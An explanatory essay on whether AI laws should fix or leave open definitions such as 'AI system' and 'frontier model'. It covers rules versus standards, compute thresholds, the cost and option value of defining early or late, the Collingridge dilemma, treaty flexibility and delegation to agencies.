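# When to fix definitions in AI regulation and when to leave them open

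## What does a definition do in a law, and how can it be left open?

A legal definition states what a term means in one law, whatever it means elsewhere. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually define terms such as "AI system", "frontier model" or "deployer". Drafters can give each term a fixed definition, which applies according to stated facts such as a number or a list, or an open one, which an agency, a court or a later negotiation will fill in. The choice is awkward in AI because the technology can change a good deal between a statute's first draft and its entry into force.

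Definitions determine who has duties under a law. They also set what the law covers and what powers the agency enforcing it has, as Maas explains in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of 101 definitions. Even a distinction that looks purely technical can determine who is responsible for a harm. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, gives some obligations to providers of AI models and others to providers of AI systems, which are products that contain a model along with an interface and other components. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary between the two often remains unclear. They cite the case of AlienChat, a chatbot application in China. A court there convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It held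 them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the output. If those components counted as part of the model, the blame might shift to the model's developer.

A legal definition can be over-inclusive, covering things that lawmakers did not mean to regulate, or under-inclusive, leaving out things that they did. The US Congress has written definitions of both kinds. The over-inclusive one is its first statutory definition of AI, in a 2018 defence act. It consists of five overlapping descriptions, one of which covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), observes that this could include basic statistical models and rule-based software that few practitioners would call AI. The breadth suited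 a department that wanted one label for budgets and planning, but it caused problems when other drafters copied the wording into regulation, where precision matters more.

Congress wrote a second definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The list omits generating text or images, which Adams and colleagues treat as the definition's most notable weakness. A lawyer could reply that a chatbot is covered because it produces text by predicting one word fragment after another, but coverage of the decade's best-known AI products would then depend on winning that argument.

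### The term and its definition

The 2020 definition is also what the US government now means by "Super Intelligence". In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to use that phrase, or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order defines the new term by reference to the 2020 act. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the scope of federal law. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and companies' duties under federal AI provisions stay the same.

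If Congress changed the definition in the 2020 act, the act's reach would change even if the term stayed the same. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. Wiley expects that the proposals may extend to related provisions, such as those in the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research funding.

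New labels can create ambiguity. Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that AI companies typically use "superintelligence", as one word, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research, but half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Readers of an American government document now have to work out whether the new term means the hypothetical intellect or AI in general.

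Lawyers distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. *Vagueness and Ambiguity* (2010), a blog post for law students, calls a text ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, and vague if it uses a concept whose application to particular cases is indefinite. "Model" is ambiguous in AI law, because Sun and colleagues found that some definitions treat it as the artefact that comes out of training and others as a representation of something in the world. The 2018 defence definition is vague where it refers to systems that act "without significant human oversight". Readers know roughly what the phrase means, but not how many checks an hour make oversight significant. Drafters can remove ambiguity by choosing one meaning, but they can remove vagueness only by drawing a line on a continuous scale, and any such line will look arbitrary to those just on the wrong side of it.

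### Rules, standards and four ways of leaving a term open

The difference between fixed and open definitions is an example of an older distinction in legal theory, between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In AI law, "more than 10^26 operations" works as a rule, and "significant generality", a phrase from the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model, works as a standard. Rules typically take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

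Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from the question of how detailed it is, which people easily confuse. A rule may be a single number, or it may be complex. The final text of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a number of computing operations with a minimum cost in dollars and added separate figures for models adapted from others. Standards can be complex too. The European Commission has seven criteria for deciding whether a model belongs in the AI Act's most demanding category, and it must still make a judgement after considering them. So when a one-number definition covers the wrong models, it may be too simple, and a more detailed rule might fix the problem as well as a standard would.

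Drafters can leave a term open in four ways. The most radical is not to define it. Courts in many jurisdictions will then give the word its ordinary meaning, and Maas warns that for phrases such as "frontier AI" this may differ from what experts understand by them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, rejects this option for its own subject, arguing that because the meaning of "frontier model" is not self-evident, leaving it undefined would make the scope of the law unacceptably uncertain. A better version of the same idea is to leave AI out of the text and regulate discrimination, unsafe products or deceptive practices whatever tool produces them. Adams and colleagues think drafters should consider this more often. They note that a 2019 US bill on "automated decision systems", which avoided defining AI by its technique, needed no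 update after ChatGPT appeared, when other drafters were rewriting their definitions. Neutral wording can still contain assumptions about technology. Early internet copyright law, for example, was written for central intermediaries who could take material down, and it fitted peer-to-peer networks badly.

Drafters can also supply a definition but leave it open by including a vague standard. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models", and one part of the definition required "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order gave examples, including helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. These examples reduce the doubt, but somebody still has to decide whether a model's performance is high enough and the risk serious enough to meet the definition.

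Delegation leaves a smaller and more clearly marked gap, because lawmakers settle the form of the definition and let an agency set one value in it. Under SB 1047, a California state agency would have set the number of operations from January 2027 onwards, but it could not have changed the minimum cost of 100 million dollars, which was fixed in the statute. Delegation need not produce a public number. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI created a voluntary government review of "covered frontier" models, as Austin and Barsky describe in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026). Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the order also directed three departments to establish a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. To the extent that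 this benchmark decides which models are covered, developers cannot tell from any published text whether theirs are.

Finally, lawmakers can adopt a working definition provisionally so that work can begin. Executive Order 14110 contained one alongside its vague standard. Until the Department of Commerce issued its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers could apply that test without judgement, and only its duration was left open. Commerce had not completed a replacement when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the provisional thresholds applied for as long as the order was in force. SB 1047 explicitly provided for such a delay. If the state agency missed its deadline, the initial thresholds would have stayed in force until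 it acted.

### Where a definition sits, and why penalties matter

A term may be defined at several levels of law, and some are harder to change than others. Statutes and treaties are the hardest, because amending a statute means passing another one, and amending a treaty requires the agreement of states that may have wanted different things from it. An agency rule is also binding, but the agency can revise it without going back to the legislature. In the United States, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which *Legal Considerations* estimates takes from several months to several years. Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, is easier still to revise, but courts are generally free to disagree with it. Courts interpret a definition only when somebody brings a dispute. No court has yet interpreted the 2018 defence definition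 in any significant way, so its vaguest phrases are still unclear.

A dispute over electric motors shows how the levels interact. Congress had defined "small electric motor" in an energy conservation statute, but without enough detail to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that set the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 the court found that the statute could support either reading and deferred to the department's. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts no longer owe agencies that kind of deference, so a court today might well choose between the two readings itself.

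When a law carries penalties, the legislature can leave less to these lower levels, and must be less vague about what it leaves. People can use the law as a guide to conduct only if it is definite enough for them to know what it requires, which *Vagueness and Law*, a volume of philosophical and legal essays, places among the foundations of the rule of law. Punishing a developer for failing to file a report makes little sense if the developer could not have known that the duty applied. The US Constitution requires this kind of notice, known as fair notice, and not only in criminal law. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against two television networks because the broadcasting regulator had not told them beforehand that a fleeting expletive or a moment of nudity could break its rules.

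Uncertainty also does damage before any case reaches a court. *Legal Considerations* points out that some companies will do more than the law requires out of caution, while others will break it without meaning to. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by notifying companies individually. The European Commission can designate a particular model as falling into the AI Act's top category, and if the extra duties begin only with the designation, the provider knows whether they apply even though the criteria are open. A legislature that wants to fine companies for failing to recognise on their own that a law covers them needs a definition closer to a rule.

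### Training compute and the other things a definition can test

For the most advanced models, lawmakers have often found their rule in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The formula ignores some smaller amounts of computation, and for designs that activate only some of their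 parameters on each token, N should include only the active ones.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under 10^25, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its top category. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would cross it, at about 1.02 × 10^25. The developer can calculate this before training from two figures it must choose anyway, and a regulator can check the result. But the model's abilities don't change in any particular way between 15 and 17 trillion tokens. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a threshold can stop serving its purpose if either proxy becomes less accurate.

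*Legal Considerations* distinguishes five kinds of thing that a definition of this sort can test, and compute belongs to the first.

| What the definition tests | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 10^26 operations in training | Efficient models below the line may become just as capable |
| Capabilities | Performance equal to that of a 2024 model with 10^26 operations | Good benchmarks are hard to build, and results come only after training |
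| Risk | Ability at tasks that seriously endanger security | Harder still to measure than capability |
| Novelty | A model whose abilities regulators do not yet understand | Needs a proxy, or an official to decide what is familiar |
| Context of use | Number of business users in the EU | Seldom enough without another test |

Novelty is the least familiar of these in AI law, but it has a precedent in American chemicals regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list is legally new. A similar definition of "frontier model" would stay current, because models would drop out of the category as regulators came to understand them. But somebody would have to keep the list and decide when a model is understood well enough to go on it.

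Most definitions combine several tests, and their scope depends heavily on whether the drafters join those tests with "or" or "and". The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or models with equivalent performance, so it would have reached more models as training became more efficient. To be covered by the final version, a model had to exceed the compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. The cost condition excluded nothing in 2024, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million, but it would have excluded more large models as computing became cheaper.

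## Does it cost less to define early or late?

Working out what a legal term covers costs money, whether it happens before a law passes or afterwards. A legislature that writes a rule pays for research, drafting and negotiation in advance. If it writes a standard, it pays less, but each company must then take legal advice on what the standard requires, and a regulator or court must answer the same question when there is a dispute. Kaplow therefore argues that rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case, because the legislature does the work once instead of leaving others to repeat it. If cases are rare or very different from one another, the legislature may waste effort on situations that never arise.

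An example with made-up figures illustrates how much depends on the number of cases. Suppose that a precise definition of some category of AI product costs 5 million dollars to write, and saves 20,000 dollars in legal work each time somebody has to decide whether a product belongs in the category. The definition pays for itself after 250 decisions:

5,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 250

If a definition must be used in 250 decisions to be worth writing, it reaches that point in three months at 1,000 decisions a year, but takes 25 years at 10 a year. A definition in AI is unlikely to stay accurate for nearly that long. If it stays accurate for three years, it must be used in at least 84 decisions a year to be worth writing.

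Thousands of companies sell or use software that might be an "AI system", while only a few developers train models that might be "frontier models". If the number of companies affected were the only consideration, lawmakers should fix the meaning of "AI system" and leave "frontier model" open. US lawmakers have tended to do the reverse, writing loose definitions of AI and exact compute thresholds for the largest models.

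The cases covered by "AI system" vary so much that a rule correctly sorting spam filters, surgical robots and chatbots would cost far more than 5 million dollars to write, if anyone could write it at all. A definition of "frontier model" can be worth its cost because much more than a lawyer's fee can depend on a single model. Finding out what the law requires costs less under a rule than under a standard, and Kaplow argues that people are then more likely to act on it. Suppose that a clear line leads developers to take precautions they would otherwise have missed, and that these prevent an average of 1 million dollars of harm per model. Ten decisions a year would then save 10.2 million dollars, including legal fees, and the definition would recover its 5 million dollar cost in about six months.

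A precise definition will misclassify some products that a careful judge would have got right, and these mistakes reduce the saving. If the rule adds one such mistake in every 50 decisions, at a cost of 500,000 dollars each, the average loss is 10,000 dollars per decision. That halves the original saving and raises the break-even point from 250 decisions to 500.

### Standards that nobody has applied

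A standard can become more precise without further work by the legislature. Each time a court decides whether some speed was unreasonable on a wet road or near a school, drivers learn a little more about what the standard requires, and after enough decisions it works much like a rule. But this depends on people bringing cases. Where cases are rare, the standard can stay as vague as it was when it passed, as the 2018 defence definition has so far.

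If the harm is also catastrophic, the first authoritative ruling may come in a lawsuit about the catastrophe. Choosing by the number of cases alone therefore favors a standard where courts are least able to settle what it requires in time. This is mainly an objection to leaving that task to courts. A regulator can designate particular models before any accident, although it too needs some experience before it can explain its decisions well enough to guide the next developer.

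### What waiting is worth

Lawmakers who decide against a rule today can still write one later. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares adopting a law to investing in a productive asset. The legislature cannot recover what it spent if the law proves ineffective, and it doesn't know in advance how much good the law will do. It can usually postpone the decision, but it gives up the law's benefits while it waits. Economists call the freedom to invest later, with better information, a real option. Adopting a law now uses up that option, so lawmakers should generally wait unless the expected benefits exceed the costs by enough to make up for losing it.

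In a second made-up example, a legislature has two candidate definitions and no idea which is right. The right one would be worth $4 million a year for five years in avoided disputes and prevented harm, and the wrong one would be worth nothing. After one year, everybody will know which is right. Writing a definition costs $5 million, as before.

| Choice | Expected benefit (millions) | Expected cost (millions) | Net (millions) |
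|---|---|---|---|
| Define now and never revise | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then define | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Define now, replace at full cost if wrong | 18 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Define now, replace for 1 million if wrong | 18 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

If the legislature can never revise its choice, waiting is worth 6 million dollars more than guessing. If it can replace a wrong definition at full cost, the advantage shrinks to half a million, and once a replacement costs less than 4 million, defining now is better. If the first year is so dangerous that the right definition would be worth more than 5 million dollars in that year alone, the legislature should define at once even if a replacement costs as much as the original. So the value of waiting depends heavily on how easily lawmakers can correct themselves. A regulation is easier to correct than a statute, but it is open to legal challenges that a statute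 is not, as *Legal Considerations* points out, and has less democratic legitimacy.

The example assumes that the legislature learns the answer just by waiting a year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI and treats waiting differently. In its model, a firm that waits sees the technology improve but learns nothing about using it in its own organisation, whereas a firm that runs a pilot learns this at a limited cost and can still abandon the project. The closest equivalent in lawmaking is a working definition attached to a light duty such as reporting. The regulator finds out which models the definition covers and which developers dispute it before anyone has to pay a heavy fine based on it.

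*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier work on real options that being able to postpone a decision does not by itself create an option. The holder also needs a credible right to act later, a real decision to make at that point, and a limit on the possible loss. A legislature that postpones a definition may not face a real decision later if it has no date by which it must return to the subject. For the most dangerous uses of AI, the possible loss may also have no limit.

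Harm can build up while regulators wait to fix a definition, and some of it may be irreversible. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets out the trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be the best policy if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is more valuable if they learn slowly and the climate may tip quickly. AI fits neither case well, because researchers learn a lot about each model while developers are already training the next one.

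*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar problem in AI safety research, which is when to add an extra period of learning during the development of increasingly strong models. Early knowledge protects more of the development that follows, but it loses value as capabilities advance. Postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger models make it more productive and the early findings would have become outdated. Even then, the added risk in the meantime can outweigh the gain. Definitions become outdated in much the same way, so expecting this year's definition to be out of date in three years is a weak reason to wait, unless a later one would last longer or fit better by enough to make up for the years without one.

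Postponing a definition also does not pause the technology. Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguishes learning by doing, in which society scales a technology up and may irreversibly spread something dangerous, from learning by waiting, in which time passes and the benefits come later. Unless some other law holds developers back, they keep scaling up while a legislature discusses definitions, so society learns by doing even though the legislature may think it is waiting.

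### The Collingridge dilemma

Delay also changes who has a stake in the definition. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time those effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

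Both halves of the dilemma apply to definitions. Early on, drafters don't know whether compute, generality or autonomy will correlate with the harm they worry about. Later they may know, but by then companies will have products and contracts whose value depends on what the definition covers. Once companies have organised their compliance around an early definition and other legislatures have copied it, correcting a mistake in it meets the same resistance as regulating late.

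*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares several decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that governments managed many risks well despite the dilemma. Often the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A regulator who knows what a pollutant does to the lungs can set a limit on it without understanding the engine that emits it. Control usually came late, for example after manufacturers had put millions of dirty cars on the road, but it eventually brought the risks under control. The article counts late control as a success only where the delay doesn't lead to sudden environmental collapse or irreversible damage.

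The same article places AI among the harder cases, as one of several "weakly defined technologies" in which a single name covers many different activities. Laws aimed at the name risk covering some activities they shouldn't and missing others they should, and people can evade a fixed boundary as research advances. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew fixed boundaries, which scientists easily avoided through incremental advances.

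Drafters can avoid part of this problem by defining the harm or the dangerous capability rather than the technique. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on AI governance, Maas is sceptical of bans on techniques, because techniques either have both good and bad uses or are hard to link to identifiable harms, and proposes focusing on capabilities. That helps with the shortage of early knowledge, since people already know why it would be bad for a novice to be able to make a biological weapon, but the difficulty then lies in measuring capabilities.

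Genus and Stirling think later writers have focused on Collingridge's dilemma and neglected his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer choices they could correct cheaply after finding an error. For a drafter, this would mean spending less effort on predicting the right definition and more on making a wrong one easy to find and replace.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

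A political argument for settling definitions early is that parties agree more easily on a rule before they know whom it will hurt. Economists who study constitutions call this the veil of uncertainty. Suppose three companies each have an equal chance of being the only one above some threshold in three years. Each has a reason to judge the threshold on its merits, since it might end up on either side. Once one of them has trained a model above the threshold, it will want the threshold raised, and its rivals will be happy with any threshold that applies only to their competitor.

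AI companies can often predict whether a definition will cover them. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so in 2023 the companies with the most computing power would have had a fair idea that a threshold of 10^26 operations would apply to them, and a small start-up would have known that it would not. The argument for settling definitions before companies know how they will be affected is stronger for terms whose future reach is unclear, such as "autonomy".

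Uncertainty can also deter a government from signing an agreement if it cannot tell whether the agreement will hurt it, particularly if it is averse to risk and the agreement is permanent. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) proposes that states insure themselves against this uncertainty by limiting how long the agreement lasts. It predicts that they will do so more often when uncertainty and aversion to risk are high, and less often when renegotiation is expensive. A test on a random sample of agreements strongly supported both predictions. *Flexibility in International Agreements* (Helfer, 2013) likewise compares clauses that let states revise or leave a treaty to insurance policies.

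The data come from 234 agreements that Koremenos drew at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged what problems the states faced and another recorded what the agreements contained, so that a coder's opinion of the problem could not affect the record of the solution. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that in 60 per cent of the agreements the states faced high uncertainty about what the consequences would be. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on the sample, finds some kind of flexibility in 96 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed end date.

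The 1962 coffee agreement illustrates how an end date can make a deal possible. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Everyone could see whom a permanent allocation would hurt, so uncertainty about who would lose could not make agreement easier. The states agreed because the quotas would expire, and they revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent under that of 1983. Koremenos argues that the end date made the promise more credible, since each state had an interest in keeping to the terms while they lasted.

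A series of food agreements between the United States and Taiwan is a closer parallel to the problem of definitions. The two governments made four between 1957 and 1967, each for a limited time, and the terms became more precise over the series. The fourth added supply periods, maximum quantities and requirements for shipping payments. Each renewal gave the parties a chance to write down what they had learned from the previous agreement.

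The sample is limited as evidence about AI. It contains only agreements that entered into force, so it can't be used to count the negotiations that failed because the parties wanted too much precision or too little. It also mostly covers end dates, which are a different kind of flexibility from an open term. The evidence on vague wording is mixed. Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, finds vague language in almost 40 per cent of human rights agreements and only 2 per cent of economic ones, and defends it as a rational choice by states that intend to cooperate. Kassab and Zaki (2025), in *Agree to disagree?*, studied five climate agreements from 1995 to 2018 and found that vagueness generally made countries less likely to ratify. Vague agreements were also less binding once ratified, and were associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. Five agreements are a small sample,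 and the emissions finding is a correlation, but the ratification finding counts against the common assumption that vague terms bring more countries in. An end date looks like the safer form of flexibility, because the parties know exactly what they have promised until that date.

### The case for defining early

One argument for defining terms early is that uncertainty makes it harder for firms to comply. This argument is strongest for terms that apply to thousands of firms, because when a law covers only a handful of large developers, the regulator can notify each one individually.

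Supporters of early definitions argue that delay can cost far more than haste. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems the costs of delaying intervention often multiply, while those of intervening early often only add up. For example, if harm starts at 1 million dollars a year and doubles annually, it totals 31 million after five years, while precautions at 2 million a year total 10 million. Critics can answer that not every harm compounds, and the paper claims only that this reasoning supports precaution in certain cases. An early definition also doesn't help if it covers the wrong models, because the harm keeps doubling and the legislature may think it has dealt with the problem.

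The next premise, that opposition grows as companies acquire more to lose, is plausible, but support for regulation can grow as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews environmental disputes in which advocates of control often lost the first round or two but did better later, once the harm was larger and the methods of reducing it were more familiar. AI companies also have enough money to oppose a definition at the first draft, so acting early does not avoid opposition.

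Finally, the argument's weakest point is its assumption that early mistakes can be corrected. The 2020 American definition is still in the statute six years later, although it doesn't mention generated text or images. The assumption is much more believable if the definition is set by an agency rule or has an expiry date. Without either of these or something similar, the legislature is choosing the first row of the second example, where it guesses once and has to live with the result.

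### The case for defining late

One argument for defining late is that drafters do not yet know which features of AI cause which harms, so a fixed definition will probably pick the wrong feature. This is a good argument against defining AI by its techniques, but it is weaker where the harm is already familiar, as with discrimination in hiring or help in making weapons. Drafters can define those outcomes now, regardless of how future models work.

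Supporters of waiting also expect regulators to know more soon. They may be right, but developers hold much of the information regulators need and have little reason to share it unless a law requires them to. That law would have to define who must report. Regulators may therefore need an early definition, even a rough one, to get the information they are waiting for.

Another premise is that a wrong definition is hard to remove once companies and other laws rely on it. An expiry date would partly address this, but an AI law could be left with a gap if the definition lapsed before its replacement was ready. When the START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2009, the United States and Russia lost the ability to monitor each other's arsenals for more than a year, until a new treaty came into force. Lawmakers can avoid such a gap by keeping the old definition in force until they adopt another,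 but they would then be under less pressure to revise it.

The last premise, that existing law will cope in the meantime, is partly true. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that AI mostly accelerates and transforms activities that already fall within traditional jurisdictions, and that early efforts to regulate cyberspace sometimes went too far. Discrimination law, for example, still applies to a bank that discriminates with an algorithm. But much of general law compensates or punishes after somebody has been hurt, and it seldom requires a developer to report a training run or test a model beforehand. Courts can make up for some of the delay by awarding damages for ordinary harms, but not for a harm too large for any company to pay for.

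## Who gains from an unclear term?

A legislature might leave a term open after weighing only the public costs and benefits, but some of the people who negotiate a text also have their own interests in keeping the term unclear. An unclear term can help them delay a rule, win signatures from people who disagree, avoid a hard decision, or keep control over what their own duties mean.

### Asking for a definition first

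Opponents of a rule can delay it by insisting that everybody agree on what it covers before discussing its content. The request sounds reasonable and takes little effort to make. Where decisions need consensus, one participant can keep the question open by raising one difficult case after another, while the people the rule was meant to protect go without it. Critics of the UN talks on autonomous weapons have suspected some states of this tactic.

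It is hard to tell from the outside whether a delay is deliberate. In 2017 New York City's council created a task force to address the city's use of AI. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes how the task force stalled over the scope of "automated decision systems". One city agency argued that the task force's definition was so broad that it might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its 18 months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. City agencies would have faced that oversight, so they gained from the delay whether or not they wanted it. But the spreadsheet objection was also fair, because a definition that included every formula would have been far too broad.

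Governments that feel pressure to act can also set up a body that does little. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War arms control, argues that states create weak, face-saving institutions when there is social pressure to build an institution but lasting disagreement about whether it is worth having. A working group on definitions could serve this purpose well, since its members can point to their meetings as evidence of progress.

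### Wording that opponents can both sign

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording they leave unclear on purpose so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. Sue Biniaz, the US State Department's top environmental lawyer for more than 25 years, wrote a paper on how climate negotiators have resolved differences through punctuation and 30 other devices. Bellinger (2016) recommends it in *Climate Change Agreements*.

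Legislators do the same. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* compares an ambiguous provision to a lottery, which a court or an agency will draw later. Suppose that two coalitions need each other's votes. A bill is worth 10 to each of them if a court later adopts its own reading, and −6 if the court adopts the other's. A precise text would lose one coalition's votes. If the text is ambiguous and the odds are even, each coalition can expect a gain:

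0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

Both therefore vote for the bill. Now suppose that the coalition that loses in court would be worse off by 12 instead of 6. At even odds, each coalition would expect to lose 1 and should vote against the bill. But if each is 60 per cent confident that the court will take its side, each expects to gain 1.2, and the bill passes. Their estimates cannot both be right. Whichever reading the court adopts, one coalition gains 10 and the other loses 12, so together they are worse off by 2 than if they had dropped the bill. Until the court rules, companies also have to follow the law without knowing what it means.

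Negotiators who settle for vague wording usually hope it will still achieve something, though less than firm wording would. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, tested whether it does. They count wording as flexible if it is vague, optional or subject to conditions. The effect of flexible wording is hard to measure because negotiators tend to use it for the most demanding duties, which states would neglect more often whatever the wording.

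The two researchers found a text without this problem in the Paris Principles, a non-binding set of standards for national human rights institutions, which are independent agencies that monitor how a government treats people. Four representatives of such institutions drafted the principles behind the scenes at a three-day meeting in 1991, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged two years later. The drafters lacked the time and information to reserve firm wording for the easy safeguards. Because they knew little about some kinds of institution, particularly Latin American ombudsmen, they tended to give those institutions' typical features weaker wording or leave them out.

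Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries had given its institution. The principles recommend eight of these in firm language and nine in flexible language, and omit five. Experts later rated the firmly worded safeguards as slightly more important than the flexible ones and about as hard to implement.

Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated probability of having a safeguard was 55 per cent if the principles omitted it and 74 per cent if they recommended it firmly. Flexible wording had no detectable effect compared with omission. Firm wording had a larger effect in authoritarian states, where it raised the probability from 42 to 81 per cent. Those states may also have become less likely to adopt the flexibly worded safeguards, with a probability of 64 per cent before the meeting and 44 per cent after it. This last finding is less certain because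 it compares different countries and covers only 30 authoritarian states.

Linos and Pegram suggest that a government that finds an agreement burdensome will concentrate on the duties that outsiders can check and do less about the rest. In a shorter article, they warn that states could likewise meet firm obligations to reduce emissions while neglecting vaguer ones to adapt to climate change. An AI law might have the same effect if it required developers both to report training runs above 10^26 operations and to take "appropriate" safety measures. A reluctant developer could file perfect reports and spend less on safety. Fines and courts, which the Paris Principles lacked, might prevent this.

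### Leaving the decision to an agency or a court

Legislators who leave a term for an agency to define avoid an argument among themselves and can blame the agency if it defines the term badly. The agency takes on the political risk, and companies have to wait for its decision. But delegation can be good policy. O'Shaughnessy recommends broad definitions in some statutes, with agencies writing more precise ones after consulting the companies involved.

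Political scientists have studied when legislatures leave such gaps. When US states introduced managed care into Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, Idaho passed a short, vague law and Texas passed a longer, more specific one. Ireland's law on sexual harassment was also precise, while Germany's was ambiguous. Huber and Shipan (2002) argue in *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes* that such differences are systematic and even predictable. *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, another chapter of their book, examines every bill affecting Medicaid recipients that US states enacted over two years. A third chapter, *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, tests the theory on 19 parliamentary democracies.

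Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of anonymous reading notes on the book, reports that legislators leave an agency less discretion when they disagree with it about policy or have the capacity to write detailed laws. They leave more when the issue is technically complex, when they have other ways of controlling the agency and, in presidential systems, when the two chambers disagree with each other.

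The main measure in this research was the number of words in a statute, which is a poor guide to the precision of a single term. "More than 10^26 operations" is far shorter than the 2018 defence definition of AI and much more exact. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, used software that counts legal provisions by analysing the grammar of each sentence. They found that twentieth-century US state statutes contained more provisions after reforms made state agencies more independent, which fits Huber and Shipan's account. The software agreed moderately well with human coders on which provisions grant powers, but poorly on which ones impose constraints. *Legislating for Litigation* finds that Congress writes about twice as much detail when it relies heavily on private lawsuits to enforce a statute.

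So legislators may leave a term vague simply because they trust the agency or have too few staff to write anything better. The finding about disagreement between chambers comes closest to evidence of deliberate avoidance, because two chambers that cannot agree on a definition can still agree to let an agency choose. AI is technically complex, and many legislatures have few specialists, so their AI laws would probably contain vague terms even if nobody stood to gain from them.

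### Keeping control over one's own duties

Anyone with a duty has a reason to prefer wording that is hard to check. Linos and Pegram give the example of a state that promises to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical and destroys 500, which plainly breaks the promise. If the state had promised to destroy "substantial quantities", it could argue that it had complied. Employers have similar room under New York City's law on hiring software because they judge for themselves whether the law covers them. This makes it harder for job applicants to show that an employer has broken the law.

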